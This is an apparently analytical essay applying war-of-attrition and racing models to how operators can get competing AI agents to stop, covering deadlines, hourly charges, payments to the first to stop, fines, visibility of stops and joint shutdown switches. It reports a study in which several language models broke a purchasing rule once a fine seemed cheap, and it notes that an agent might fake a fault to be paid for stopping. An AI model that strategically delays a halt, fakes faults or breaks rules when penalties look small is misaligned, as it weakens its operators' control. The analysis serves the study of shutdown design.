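The formula gives a longer deadline when delay does little harm, when the agents gain a lot from having their own plans chosen, or when good plans are not much better than poor ones. Each of these makes an agent less willing to give way. The best deadline is zero if the agents start out too pessimistic about each other's plans, because they would take too long to change their minds. With these numbers, a coin toss at hour 0 is better once p is above about 0.75. The original standoff is the extreme case in which p = 1. Neither agent can learn anything from the other's persistence,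 so there is no reason to let the standoff continue.

A penalty for failing to agree can shorten the best deadline. Damiano and colleagues extend their model to include such a penalty. In the example, a penalty of 3 points each would reduce the final wait from 2.5 hours to 1 hour and the best deadline to 6.1 hours.

### What people do as a deadline approaches

Negotiators often settle at the last moment. Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker (1988) found this in laboratory bargaining, where agreements clustered near the end of the time allowed. The details of the bargaining problem affected this clustering much less than they affected other features of the outcome. Williams (1983) found that, in a sample of court cases, 70% of the cases settled in the last 30 days before trial, and 13% on the day of the trial.

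The strict-deadline calculation also produces a cluster. With T = 8 and P = 10, 15% of contests end at the last instant because one or both agents give way. But theorists have found several other explanations for last-minute agreements, many of which Damiano and colleagues summarise. In a model by Ma and Manove, offers may take a random time to arrive, so bargaining picks up as the risk of missing the deadline grows. In one by Yildiz, negotiators hold out because they are too optimistic about how strong their position will be at the end, and the effect disappears if they don't know when the deadline will come. A burst of stops at T is therefore weak evidence about why the agents waited.

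In a model by Sandholm and Vulkan, each player has its own deadline and keeps it secret. Both demand everything until one reaches its deadline and concedes everything. In the earlier example, an agent with a 6-hour budget stopped at hour 0 because its rival knew about the limit. If Sandholm and Vulkan's result applies here, an operator that sets different deadlines for its agents may need to tell each agent the other's deadline to get one to stop early.

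Tight deadlines can make agreement less likely. *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines* reports an experiment that varied how long people had to reach an agreement. Having less time made little difference to their first proposals, concessions or settlements, but they failed to agree more often, especially when their first proposals were far apart. Among the pairs that did agree, last-moment agreements were more common under time pressure, but this difference disappeared when the analysis included the pairs that failed. The increase in failures fits the strict-deadline calculation. With P = 10, shortening the deadline from 8 hours to 2 raises the share of pairs in which the operator catches both agents from 5% to 17%.

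These people were bargaining, which differs from a halting game because an agreement needs both sides and a halt needs only one agent. AI agents may also behave differently from people near a deadline. In the games of war and peace described at the start, agents that knew which period was the last made most of their attacks in the first period.

### When agents expect an extension

All these predictions assume that the operator will keep to the deadline. Damiano and colleagues point out that the operator must commit both to not extending the deadline and to not ending the contest before it.

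The second is easy to overlook. In the lenient case with an 8-hour deadline, both agents know at hour 3 that neither will stop for another 5 hours. Each would save 5 points if the operator split the jobs immediately. If they expect the operator to agree, the real deadline is hour 3, and with a 3-hour deadline neither agent stops voluntarily. They would then ask for the split at hour 0. This suits the agents, but not an operator that wanted one of them to give up without getting anything in return.

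A strict deadline is weaker if the agents think it may be extended. Suppose they think that, if both are still running at T, the operator will restart the clock with probability e instead of charging them. A new round of the same contest is worth nothing to either agent on average, so at the last instant they act as if the charge were (1 − e)P. If P = 10 and e = 0.5, each stops with probability one third instead of one half, and the share of pairs that run past the deadline rises from 5% to 9%. Similarly, a charge of 90 that the agents think has a 10% chance of being imposed has the same effect as a certain charge of 9.

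In the lenient case, the agents are waiting for the split at the deadline, so if they expect an extension, they continue to stop voluntarily until later in the run. If they think there is a 50% chance that the operator will restart the 8-hour clock, reaching the deadline is worth 2.5 points instead of 5. Voluntary stops then continue until hour 5.5, and the agents wait only through the last 2.5 hours. As a result, 33% of pairs reach the deadline, instead of 55%.

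If the agents are certain that they will get exactly one 2-hour extension, they have a 10-hour deadline. If they expect every deadline to move, they have no deadline, and the forecast returns to a constant hazard of 0.1. An operator can make its date more believable by scheduling the cutoff in advance and giving up the power to change it. But it then can't extend the deadline for a good reason, such as a job that would be dangerous to leave half finished.

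### A checklist for choosing T

- Decide whether the contest has to end by T or every agent has to be off by then. In the latter case, apply the deadline to the survivor too, and expect earlier stops.
- Work out the shortest time in which the agents can finish or hand over their work safely. Allow more only if they will learn something useful from each other's persistence.
- Estimate what an agent gets if both are still running at T, compared with stopping just before. If this is a gain of s points, expect no voluntary stops in the last s/c hours, and none at all if T is shorter than that.
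- If a forced stop would do harm, choose a charge that makes one unlikely. For identical agents, the chance of catching both is e^(−2cT/V) × (V/(V + P))². With T = 6 in the base case, keeping it below 1% takes a charge of about 45 points.
- Check that an agent can still stop in the final moments and that its stop will register before the charge takes effect.
- Reduce both the charge and any promised share by the chance that the agents expect an extension. Past deadlines that the operator moved are the best guide to this.
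- Announce the date unless speed matters more than avoiding forced stops. Random enforcement with a charge ends the standoff sooner, but random enforcement with a split discourages voluntary stopping.

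## Penalties for stopping late and payments for stopping early

An operator can influence when agents stop without forcing any of them to. It can penalize each hour past a set date, penalize the last agent to stop, or reward the first. The forecasts below come from proofs or calculations about abstract players who care only about their points. Field studies of people and a few experiments with AI models give reason to doubt that real agents respond to penalties in the same way.

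### A charge for every late hour

Suppose each agent earns g = 1 point an hour while both run, and the one that outlasts the other collects V = 10 points. Without a penalty, neither agent stops, as in the earlier example with these payoffs. The operator announces that from hour D onwards it will deduct p = 3 points from each agent for every hour that both are still running.

Nobody stops before D, since until then an agent earns a point an hour and keeps its chance of the prize. After D, each agent loses p − g = 2 points an hour, so the two are in an ordinary standoff. Each agent's stopping hazard is

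λ = (p − g)/V = 0.2 an hour.

The two hazards add up to 0.4, so the first stop comes 2.5 hours after D on average. If D is hour 8, the average time of the first stop is hour 10.5, and there is a 13.5% chance that both agents are still running at hour 13.

A charge below g does not change the stopping times. At p = 0.5, the agents still gain half a point an hour by running together, so they carry on. A charge slightly above g starts a long standoff. The mean wait after D is V/(2(p − g)), which is 10 hours at p = 1.5 and 1 hour at p = 6. The operator would need a charge of about 16 points an hour to have a 95% chance that one agent stops within an hour of D.

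The operator can expect to collect less when the charge is heavier. The expected amount is pV/(p − g) points, which is 30 at p = 1.5, 15 at p = 3 and 12 at p = 6. An operator that depended on this income would have a reason to set the charge too low.

The agents gain nothing on average from the standoff, as in the base case. Décamps and colleagues call attrition "maximal" when identical players do no better than they would against a rival that never stopped.

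So far, the charge has ended once one agent stops. If it also applies to the survivor, winning is worth less. Suppose the remaining jobs would take the survivor five hours and earn 2 points an hour. A charge of 3 points an hour would make those jobs unprofitable, and both agents would stop at D. Any charge of 2 or more would leave the jobs undone. A charge of 1.5 would reduce the prize to 2.5 points and the loss from waiting to 0.5 points an hour, so the forecast hazard would be 0.2, the same as with a charge of 3 that ends when one agent stops.

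Unequal charges have the same odd effect in the mixed equilibrium as unequal prizes. If A pays 5 points an hour and B pays 3, B stops first two times out of three, even though it pays less. If each agent has a 1% chance of being unstoppable, the effect again reverses, and A stops at D 90% of the time. An operator that wants A to stop first will probably do better by charging A more, but the theory gives only qualified support for this.

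### A charge for being last

An operator may care more about the order in which agents stop than about when they stop. Stańczak and Struski provide the theory for charging the last agent to stop when waiting is profitable. Their main example is two shops that hold stock bought before its cost rose. Both will eventually have to raise their prices, but they make money at the old price until then. If one shop raises its price first, its customers go to the other, which sells more but may run out and disappoint customers. The sales that make waiting profitable also use up the stock, which limits how long a shop can wait.

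For two agents with constant terms, the model is as follows.

- Each agent picks a stopping date after hour 0 and no later than T, possibly at random. It does so privately at the start and keeps to the date whatever the other does.
- While both run, each earns g points an hour.
- If its rival stops first, an agent immediately incurs the charge Λ. It then earns (1 + δ)g an hour until its own date, where δ is the proportional rise in income from having the pool to itself.
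- An agent that has stopped gets nothing more.
- If both stop at the same moment, a coin toss decides which of them pays Λ.

No pair of fixed stopping times is an equilibrium. If A plans to stop at hour 4 and B at hour 6, A could wait until just before hour 6, still be first, and earn nearly two more points. If both plan to stop at hour 6, each has an even chance of incurring the charge and could avoid it by stopping a minute earlier. The operator therefore can't get both agents to stop at hour 6 just by recommending it.

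In the random equilibrium, an agent must be equally willing to commit to any date at which it might stop. Suppose it considers committing to a date slightly later, by a short time dt. It earns g·dt more if its rival is still running and (1 + δ)g·dt more if its rival has stopped, which averages to g(1 + δG)·dt. But with probability G′·dt its rival stops during that time, and the agent pays Λ. The gain and the loss are equal when

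G′ = (g/Λ)(1 + δG).

The stops must continue right up to T. If both agents were certain to have stopped by some earlier hour, either could commit to a slightly later date and earn more at no extra risk. Setting G(T) = 1 fixes the hour at which stopping begins, which is

(Λ/g) × ln(1 + δ)/δ

hours before T. When δ = 0, the second factor equals 1. With g = 1 and Λ = 5, stopping therefore begins 5 hours before T if a survivor earns no more than before, and 3.5 hours before T if its income doubles. Stańczak and Struski prove that this is the only equilibrium in which both players use the same plan.

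The table applies the formula with T = 12. The last column allows for the charge.

| Λ | δ | Stopping begins at hour | Mean first stop | Mean full halt | Points each agent can expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 7.0 | 8.7 | 10.3 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 1 | 8.5 | 9.9 | 11.0 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 2.0 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1 | 5.1 | 7.8 | 10.1 | 5.1 |

Doubling Λ makes each of these times twice as far from T. It also doubles the average gap between the first stop and the full halt, from 1.7 hours to 3.3 when δ = 0. With a larger charge, agents begin stopping so much sooner that they stop earlier on average, even though each is less likely to stop in any given hour once stopping has begun. With δ = 0, each agent stops with probability 20% in each hour after hour 7 if Λ = 5, and 10% in each hour after hour 2 if Λ = 10.

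The theorem requires T to be longer than the period over which the agents stop, so with δ = 0 and T = 12, Λ must be less than 12. The model also doesn't let agents stop at hour 0. If it did, the same reasoning with Λ = 15 would give each agent a 40% chance of stopping at hour 0. Otherwise, the agent would stop at a time spread evenly between hours 3 and 12. With Λ at 24 or more, both agents would stop at hour 0.

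An operator with many separate pairs can forecast how many will be in each state. If every pair has Λ = 5 and δ = 0, each agent has a 20% chance of having stopped by hour 8. Both agents are still running in 64% of pairs, only one is running in 32%, and both have stopped in 4%. Full halts are rare at first because both agents have to stop separately.

Differences between pairs make split pairs less common. Suppose half the pairs have Λ = 5 and half have Λ = 10. At hour 7, no agent in the first group has stopped, and each agent in the second has a 50% chance of having stopped. A quarter of all agents have therefore stopped, and both agents have stopped in 12.5% of pairs. If every agent had the same 25% chance of having stopped, both would have stopped in 6.25% of pairs.

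### When the order charge works differently

The forecasts in the table assume that the agents can't change their dates. Suppose Λ = 5, δ = 0 and an agent sees at hour 10 that its rival is still running. The rival's hazard is then 0.5, so by running on the agent would lose an expected 2.5 points an hour and earn only 1. It would rather stop immediately. If it sees instead that its rival has already stopped, it can't get the charge back, so it would rather run until hour 12.

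When agents can watch each other live and change their plans, Fudenberg and Tirole's reasoning about preemption applies. An agent that stops first at hour t gets t points, while its rival runs to hour 12 and gets 12 − 5 = 7. Stopping first becomes the better choice at hour 7, so one agent stops then and the other runs to the end. The first stop comes 1.7 hours earlier than in the table and the full halt 1.7 hours later. If an operator needs every agent off early, an order charge therefore suits it only when the shutdowns are scheduled and hard to cancel. Stańczak and Struski point out that a large enough fixed fee for changing a date would keep the agents to their plans. In this example, 5 points per change would be enough.

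The charge should also apply however quickly the second agent follows the first. If an operator excuses a second agent that stops within a few minutes of the first, and the agents can see each other stop, each can avoid the charge by waiting for the other and then stopping right away. Neither then has a reason to stop before T.

If the operator excuses both agents from the charge when they stop together, both stopping at T becomes an equilibrium, and the charge achieves nothing. But the operator could also use this rule to set a common stopping hour. With Λ = 10 and δ = 0, an agent that stayed on after a joint stop at hour 2 would earn at most 10 more points and lose 10 to the charge, so it has nothing to gain by being late. Any hour from 2 to 12 can work, but the two shutdowns must be scheduled for exactly the same moment. If stops within five minutes of each other counted as ties, each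 agent would gain by stopping five minutes after its rival, and the stopping times would drift towards T.

Stańczak and Struski make no claim about equilibria in which the two players use different plans, so the forecast is less reliable if the agents differ or have a convention about who goes first.

### Paying the first agent to stop

In the base case, running costs each agent c = 1 point an hour, and the standoff lasts 5 hours on average. Suppose the operator pays b points to the first agent that stops and lets the other finish the jobs. The leader payoff rises to L(t) = b − ct, while F(t) remains V − ct. Outlasting the rival is now worth only V − b more than stopping first, so each agent's hazard is

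λ = c/(V − b).

With b = 8, this rate is 0.5 an hour, and the mean time to the first stop falls from 5 hours to 1. With b = 5, the mean time falls to 2.5 hours. As with the post in the earlier example, the payment shortens the wait only if the survivor doesn't get it too.

The payment may cost the operator less than it appears to. Together, the two agents lose an average of V − b points while they wait, so the payment and the average waste always add up to 10. If the operator also pays for the computing, offering 8 points costs it no more in total than offering nothing.

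When running earns points, a payment below V has no effect, because waiting loses no points and the survivor still gets more. In that case the operator can add the hourly charge, which makes the hazard after D equal to (p − g)/(V − b). With p = 3 and b = 8, the first stop comes on average half an hour after D, compared with 2.5 hours under the charge alone.

If the payment b rises by a point an hour, it offsets everything an agent loses by waiting, so neither agent has a reason to stop while it is rising. A falling payment encourages agents to stop sooner. If it starts at 8 points and falls by 1 an hour, the first stop comes after about 40 minutes on average, and the operator pays about 7.3 points. Agents that expect the operator to raise its offer will wait as they would for a rising payment, even if the offer never changes.

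Once b exceeds V, stopping first is worth more than outlasting the rival, and the agents race to stop. With b = 12, the risk that both stop at once, leaving nobody to finish the jobs, depends on what the operator pays in a tie. If it pays neither agent, the device described earlier, in which each agent repeatedly tries to move first, gives a 9% chance of a tie at hour 0. If the two share the payment, the chance is 20%. If each gets the full 12 points, a tie is certain.

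An operator that is unsure of V should therefore err toward a smaller offer. Suppose it offers 8 points because it believes V is 10. If V is actually 12, the standoff lasts 2 hours instead of 1, a fairly small loss. If V is 7, the offer starts a race.

Payments can also encourage the behaviour that the operator is paying to end. In the base case, an agent expects to gain nothing from the standoff, but with b = 8 each agent expects 8 points just for taking part. Other agents would then have a reason to join the pool so that the operator pays them to leave. If b is above V, an agent may even provoke a halt, perhaps by faking a fault. By the theorem Thorstad discusses, an agent that prefers being stopped will try to get itself stopped. The operator can limit both problems by paying once, and only to agents that were already running when it announced the offer.

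A lump charge on the survivor has the same effect on a live standoff as a payment to the first agent that stops. Taking 8 points from the survivor reduces the prize from 10 to 2, just as b = 8 does, and the first stop again comes after an hour on average. But each agent can then expect 0 points instead of 8, so it has more reason to avoid the arrangement or try to get round it. An operator without a budget could combine the two by taking 4 points from the survivor and giving them to the agent that stopped first. The mean wait would still be an hour, and each agent could expect 4 points.

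### Fines for late parents

These calculations assume that a charge changes only an agent's payoffs. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a field study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, suggests that this can be wrong for people. Parents sometimes collected their children after closing time, and a teacher had to stay behind. After recording late arrivals for four weeks, the researchers introduced a fine in six of the centres, chosen at random. Parents who were more than ten minutes late had to pay 10 shekels per child, at a time when a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour.

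Late pick-ups at the six centres with a fine rose from an average of 8 a week each before it began to about 16 over the twelve weeks it applied. The four centres without a fine showed no such change. Lateness at the six centres did not fall when the fine ended.

A charge that is too small should have no effect, so the formula for the hourly charge can't explain an increase in lateness. Gneezy and Rustichini offer several explanations and accept that they can't tell from their data which is right. One is that parents learned something from the fine. The original contract did not mention lateness, so parents may have feared that an owner would do something drastic, such as excluding their child, if they were late too often. In their game, an owner is either severe enough to exclude a child or able only to impose a fine. Parents don't know which kind they face, so they limit their lateness to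 avoid finding out. Once they see a fine, they conclude that nothing worse will happen, and they still believe this after the fine is removed.

According to the explanation that gave the paper its title, the fine led parents to see the teacher's extra time as a service they could buy, rather than a favour they should not abuse. Gneezy and Rustichini acknowledge that this doesn't easily explain why lateness stayed high after the fine ended. To explain that, they have to assume a further norm, that people go on treating something as a commodity once it has been one.

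Their third suggestion is that a parent's lateness depends on what other parents do. If one parent is already late, the teacher has to stay anyway, so another late parent causes almost no extra trouble. There may then be two equilibria, one in which most parents are punctual and one in which many are late, and the fine may have moved parents from the first to the second. Something similar could happen when an operator asks several agents to halt, if a helpful agent thinks stopping late does no harm while others are still running.

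The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein, who looked into how the study was done, also questioned its data. A 2005 Econlib post quotes him complaining that nobody had checked the accuracy of the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to speak to the teachers. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) reports a follow-up in ten centres whose managers agreed to take Rubinstein's calls. Lateness again rose under a 10-shekel fine, and this time it rose further after the fine ended. It increased most among the families that had been late most often before the fine.

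The French town of Asnières-sur-Seine got the opposite result when its after-school centres began to fine late parents in 2013. In *La construction d'une sanction*, a study of 32 of the centres, Deschamps and Pénin (2014) found that late pick-ups fell from an average of about 159 a month to 96. The town had involved parents in designing the scheme and had justified it by the trouble lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Deschamps and Pénin credit all of these features, but the town introduced them together, so we can't tell from the comparison which ones mattered.

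Two differences from Haifa matter to an operator. A fine that grows with the delay, such as an hourly charge, gives parents a reason to hurry, whereas a Haifa parent who was already ten minutes late paid nothing extra for being an hour late. French parents also faced possible exclusion, so they could not treat the fine as the worst that could happen.

In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, a survey experiment by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, online participants read a description of the day-care situation. The fine reduced how late they expected to be, and their moral view of lateness did not shift in the way Gneezy and Rustichini had suggested. These initial results are weaker evidence than the field data because they measure what people expect to do rather than what they do.

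Parents don't gain by outlasting one another, so none of this tests a standoff. But the information explanation applies to agents with little change. Suppose two agents earn 1 point an hour and assume they will lose the equivalent of 3 points an hour by running past hour 8, although the operator has never said so. After hour 8, each stops with a hazard of 0.2. If the operator announces a charge of 0.5 points an hour, both learn that they would still gain points by running late, and neither stops.

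### What AI models do when told of a fine

A small fine can have a similar effect on some language models. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) gave twelve models the job of a company's purchasing assistant. An environmental regulation required certified suppliers for large purchases, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the prompt stated the rule firmly and mentioned no penalty, ten models always complied.

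The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Seven models complied less often, including Gemini 3 Flash, which fell from 100% to 34%, and Gemma 4 31B, which fell from 100% to 48%. The other five still complied every time. On this evidence, two agents may respond very differently to the same fine because they run on different models.

Simple cost-benefit reasoning doesn't explain all the results. In another condition, the prompt described the rule as optional but said an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200. An agent that compared costs should have chosen a certified supplier. Four models always did, but Gemini 3 Flash did only 18% of the time. The wording of the rule may have affected its choices more than the amount of the fine did.

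Across more than 6,000 violations in the study, 96% of the models' explanations mentioned the rule they were breaking. An operator could look in an agent's stated reasoning for signs that it treats a lateness charge as a price. But the experiment measured whether models followed a purchasing rule, and it had no rival or stopping time.

Penalties that agents impose on one another may be even less useful. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares people and model agents in a game where players decide how many tokens to contribute. When players could punish one another, people contributed about 12 tokens more in the final round, while the model agents contributed between 0.25 and 2.32 fewer. These agents didn't face a fixed charge set by an operator, so the result doesn't show that such charges fail, but it suggests that operators shouldn't assume agents will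 discipline latecomers as people would.

### Choosing between them

The choice between a penalty and a payment depends first on whether agents gain or lose points by running. If they gain points, they will stop only if waiting loses them points or outlasting the rival becomes unattractive, so a modest payment for stopping early won't work. If they already lose points by running, they are in a standoff, and the operator can shorten it by narrowing the gap between what the first agent to stop receives and what the survivor receives.

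An hourly charge requires an estimate of g, because a charge below g doesn't deter lateness and may signal that it is acceptable. A payment requires an estimate of V, because an offer above V starts a race. An order charge requires control over whether the agents can change their dates. An operator with poor estimates of both g and V could start with an hourly charge well above any plausible g. The agents would then stop soon after D and so pay little in total. The table's figures for the hourly and order charges assume that running earns 1 point an hour, and those for the payment and transfer assume that it costs 1 point an hour.

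| Instrument | When it suits | Forecast in the examples | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly charge while both run | Running pays, and the operator wants the agents to work until a known date | At p = 3, first stop 2.5 hours after D | A charge below g becomes a fee for staying |
| Hourly charge that also applies to the survivor | Every agent must be off soon after D | At p = 3, both stop at D | The remaining jobs go undone |
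| Lump charge for stopping last | Running pays, and the agents' shutdowns are scheduled and hard to change | At Λ = 5, δ = 0 and T = 12, first stop at hour 8.7 and full halt at hour 10.3 | If agents can change their dates, the survivor runs to T |
| Payment to the first agent that stops | Running loses points, and the operator wants one agent to finish the jobs | At b = 8, first stop after 1 hour | A payment above V starts a race, and any large payment attracts newcomers |
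| Transfer from the survivor to the first agent that stops | As for a payment, but the operator has no budget | With a transfer of 4 points, first stop after 1 hour | The operator must be able to collect from the survivor |

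## Letting agents see and trust each other's stops

Charges and payments change what an agent gets for stopping. But an agent may already be willing to stop if its rival does too, and keep going only because it can't see whether the rival has stopped or doubts that it will. An operator may then be able to get the agents to stop sooner by showing them each other's stops, or by making each agent's stop conditional on the others'.

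### A race with a shared disaster

*Racing to Ruin*, the model of two firms developing a dangerous technology, comes closest to this problem, though its results are proofs about firms rather than AI agents. Each firm progresses at the same speed until it stops for good. A firm's income rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster may strike and permanently end both firms' income. The risk of disaster depends only on the leader's progress, so it doesn't fall when one firm stops, but it disappears once both have.

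An AI version might have two agents that keep rewriting their own trading programs on a shared exchange. Each rewrite earns an agent more and takes business from its rival, but it might also bring down the exchange for good. To stop is to give up rewriting permanently. The model carries over to these agents only if all of the following hold:

- An agent that stops keeps the income from its finished program. In the base case a halted agent gets nothing more, so the model does not describe that case.
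- A disaster ends the income of both agents, including one that has already stopped.
- The risk comes from new rewrites, not from running the finished programs.
- Each agent cares only about its own future points, and expects the same of its rival.

The firms also discount future income at a rate r. A patient agent would discount at the same rate if its income had a constant hazard rate r of ending for some unrelated reason.

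### How far the race goes when stops are visible

Suppose first that each agent sees immediately when the other stops. An agent that keeps running a little longer raises all its later income by some proportion but risks losing all of it. It should stop when the hazard of disaster reaches the proportional rate at which its income would grow. The discount rate doesn't affect this choice, because the gain and the risk apply to the same future income.

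Fudenberg and Koh work this out for a "score contest", in which each firm gets a share of a prize that grows with its own progress. Suppose that an agent's progress raises its prize by 30% an hour and, when the two are level, also raises its share at a rate of 50% an hour. Its income then grows at a rate of 0.8 an hour if its rival stands still. If the hazard of disaster at hour t is 0.2e^(0.4t), it reaches 0.8 at

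t = ln(0.8/0.2)/0.4 = 3.47 hours.

Neither agent runs past this ceiling in any equilibrium. The proof works backwards. If A has already stopped by hour 3.47, B does best to stop then too, because the hazard is now at least as large as anything B could gain by pulling ahead. If both are still running at that hour, A knows that B will see it stop and will stop as well. If A continues, its best case is that B makes no further progress, and even then A does worse than by stopping. So A stops, and the same reasoning applies to B. With more than two firms, each one that stops can count on the next to follow, until the last has no reason to continue.

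The time of the full halt also has a lower limit. If one agent stops early, the other continues at least as far as it would have if its rival had never started, because in this model a rival's progress never reduces the proportional gain from one's own. The agents can't both stop before that limit, since each would rather let the other stop and carry on alone. In the example the limit is about 1.9 hours, so the full halt comes between hours 1.9 and 3.47 unless disaster strikes first.

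With these numbers, if one agent is designated to stop first, both stop at the ceiling. When shares respond much more strongly to progress, the designated agent stops earlier and the other stops some time later, still before the ceiling.

Even with perfect visibility, the race goes on too long for the agents' own good. When both advance together, neither gains any share, so each agent's income grows by only 0.3 an hour. If they could agree to stop together, they would do so when the hazard reaches 0.3, at about hour 1. The chance of disaster by then is 22%, compared with 78% by the ceiling. An operator could get the same result by fixing each agent's share at one half, because the floor and the ceiling would then both fall to hour 1.

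### When news of a stop arrives late

The argument for the ceiling assumes that the rival sees a stop and responds immediately. Fudenberg and Koh next assume a random detection lag with a mean of 1/ω hours. After this lag, a firm learns that its rival has stopped, but not when it stopped.

They use a simpler income function to show the effect. Suppose each agent now earns 1 point an hour. Its own progress raises its income at a rate α = 0.5 an hour, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate β = 0.25. The discount rate is r = 0.1, and the hazard of disaster is constant at λ = 1 (λ here refers to the disaster, not to a rival's stop). Since λ is greater than α, the ceiling is at hour 0. With instant detection, both agents would stop immediately, and each one's income would be worth 1/r = 10 points.

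If both race for ever, their incomes grow at a net rate of 0.25 an hour until disaster strikes. Racing is therefore worth

V_R = 1/(r + λ − α + β) = 1/0.85 = 1.18 points.

Suppose instead that A stops first. In a short time dt it earns dt points. With probability ω·dt, B learns of the stop and stops too, which leaves A with a safe income worth 10. Until then, discounting, the risk of disaster and B's progress reduce the value of A's position at a combined rate of 0.1 + 1 + 0.25 = 1.35 an hour. Stopping first is therefore worth

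V_S = (1 + ω/r)/(r + λ + β + ω) = (1 + 10ω)/(1.35 + ω).

The two values are equal when ω = rα/(λ − α + β) = 1/15, or a mean lag of 15 hours. If news takes longer than that, there is an equilibrium in which neither agent ever stops and disaster is certain. Equilibria in which both stop also exist, so slow news makes ruin possible rather than inevitable. If news is faster, every equilibrium ends with both agents stopping, provided that disaster doesn't come first. (Fudenberg and Koh state this example for r > α − β, which their own numbers don't satisfy. The formulas don't appear to need it, because the risk of disaster already keeps the value of racing finite.)

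The longest acceptable mean lag is 15 hours, even though disaster takes only an hour on average to arrive. With that lag, news that one agent has stopped has only a one in 16 chance of reaching its rival before disaster strikes. Stopping first is still worthwhile because a safe income is worth more than eight times as much as racing. Agents need faster news in a less dangerous race, because racing is then worth more. If λ were 0.6, the longest acceptable mean lag would fall to 7 hours.

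Even with faster news, each agent still prefers to stop second. With a mean lag of 2 hours, stopping first is worth 3.2 points, while continuing after the rival has stopped, until the news arrives, is worth 5.5, so the agents are back in a war of attrition. But the advantage of stopping second shrinks roughly in proportion to the lag, and with a mean lag of 6 minutes it is only 0.6 points. Each agent loses about 7.5 points for every hour that both keep running. As in the basic standoff, the wait is short when the advantage of stopping second is small and the loss from waiting is large.

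Fudenberg and Koh prove that, if detection is fast enough, the expected overshoot past the ceiling is at most of the order of 1/ω in every equilibrium. With the numbers above, their formula limits the average overshoot to about 21 minutes if the mean lag is one minute, and to about 15 seconds if it is one second. These limits cover even the worst equilibrium, so the actual overshoot could be much shorter.

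This gives operators a reason to publish every stop immediately. They can still keep agents' unfinished work private, so this is compatible with the earlier case for hiding progress when agents are racing to cash in first.

### When the rival may never stop

An agent might also doubt that its rival would ever stop, even if the rival learned that the agent had stopped. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm may be a type that never stops, and that its rival can't tell whether it is. They call a firm's belief that its rival is rational, meaning willing to stop, "trust" in their paper's July version and "perceived rationality" in the August version. They measure this belief as odds, so odds of 1 mean a 50% chance that the rival is willing to stop.

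There are two ways to coordinate. The agents can stop together at an agreed time, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. When news takes 2 hours on average, the outcome depends on trust as follows:

- If the chance that the rival is willing to stop is below about 9%, nobody ever stops.
- Between 9% and 17%, willing agents may all stop at hour 0, but racing for ever is also an equilibrium.
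- Above 17%, it is no longer an equilibrium for willing agents to race for ever with certainty. The chance that two of them do so is at most the square of the 17% threshold's odds divided by the actual odds. At a 50% chance, this limit is about 4%.

Better detection can make matters worse. The table shows what each plan is worth when the odds that the rival is willing to stop are 0.09, or about an 8% chance. "Wait for news" means continuing to run until the agent learns that its rival has stopped, assuming a willing rival stops at hour 0.

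| Mean detection lag | Stop together at hour 0 | Wait for news | Stop first and hope | Race for ever | What can happen in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 | Willing agents stop together, or all race |
| 1 hour | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 | All race |
| 30 minutes | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 | Racing for ever is no longer certain |

When news of a stop takes 4 hours to arrive, waiting for it is too dangerous, so an agent willing to stop does better to stop at the agreed time. When the news takes 1 hour, the agent does better to let its rival stop first and then follow. Both agents therefore wait for each other, and neither stops. Stopping first would break the deadlock, but it isn't worthwhile until news travels even faster.

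Stopping together is no longer an equilibrium once the mean lag falls below about 2 hours 19 minutes (ω above about 0.43). Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the mean lag falls to about 34 minutes (ω of about 1.79). An operator who cut the mean lag from 4 hours to 1 would therefore eliminate the only equilibrium in which the agents stop.

Cutting the lag to 30 minutes doesn't restore much safety either. At that lag and odds of 0.09, the theorem guarantees only that the chance of two willing agents racing for ever is at most 90%. Even with instant detection, the limit is 30%. If the odds were 1, the limit at a 30-minute lag would be below 1%.

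With these numbers, increasing trust helps more than speeding up detection. When the chance that the rival would stop is above 12%, speeding up detection never takes the agents through a range in which everyone races. When it is below about 5%, no speed of detection makes stopping first worthwhile. An operator could increase trust by showing each agent the other's record of keeping promises to stop, but an agent would have to believe that the record predicts what its rival will do when the stakes are higher. Believable messages between the agents might also help.

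### Pauses that can be undone

All these results assume that a stop is final. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady speed g, and disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm gets ahead of it. The firms can avoid all risk by "pacing", where both advance at speed g. But a firm's work becomes public only when the firm deploys it, after a fixed lag L, so a firm that runs at full speed can build a lead before its rival knows.

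The threat that keeps both firms pacing is that each will race for ever once it sees the other get ahead. Whether it works depends on the lag. Suppose g is half of full speed, r = 0.3, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, and the hazard is 0.2 whenever the leader is ahead of safety. For each point of current hourly income, pacing is worth 5.7 points and cheating is worth

8 − 4e^(−L/8).

With no lag, cheating is worth 4 points, so neither firm is tempted. Cheating and pacing are worth the same at a lag of about 4.5 hours, and with any longer lag the agreement fails. If the hazard were below 0.125, pacing could not last at any lag, because the risk would be too small to deter either firm. If the hazard were 0.25 or more, pacing could survive any lag. Racing is an equilibrium in every case, so the firms may still race even when the lag is short.

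Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator embedded in each firm could shorten the lag by reporting on models before the firm deploys them. An operator with access to both agents' workspaces could do the same. The operator would have to keep watching throughout a pause, but would need to check a permanent halt only once, as long as the agent can't restart.

### Stopping only when everyone agrees

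An operator can avoid both the lag and the need for trust by using a single switch. Each agent can consent to stop at any time, and the system halts them all together once every agent has consented.

In the base case, this removes the prize for outlasting the other agent, so neither gains by delaying and both consent at hour 0. They end with nothing, which is also their expected payoff in the random standoff, but the operator avoids the average wait of 5 hours. The remaining jobs go undone unless the operator gives them to another agent, so this method doesn't suit an operator who wants one of the two to finish them.

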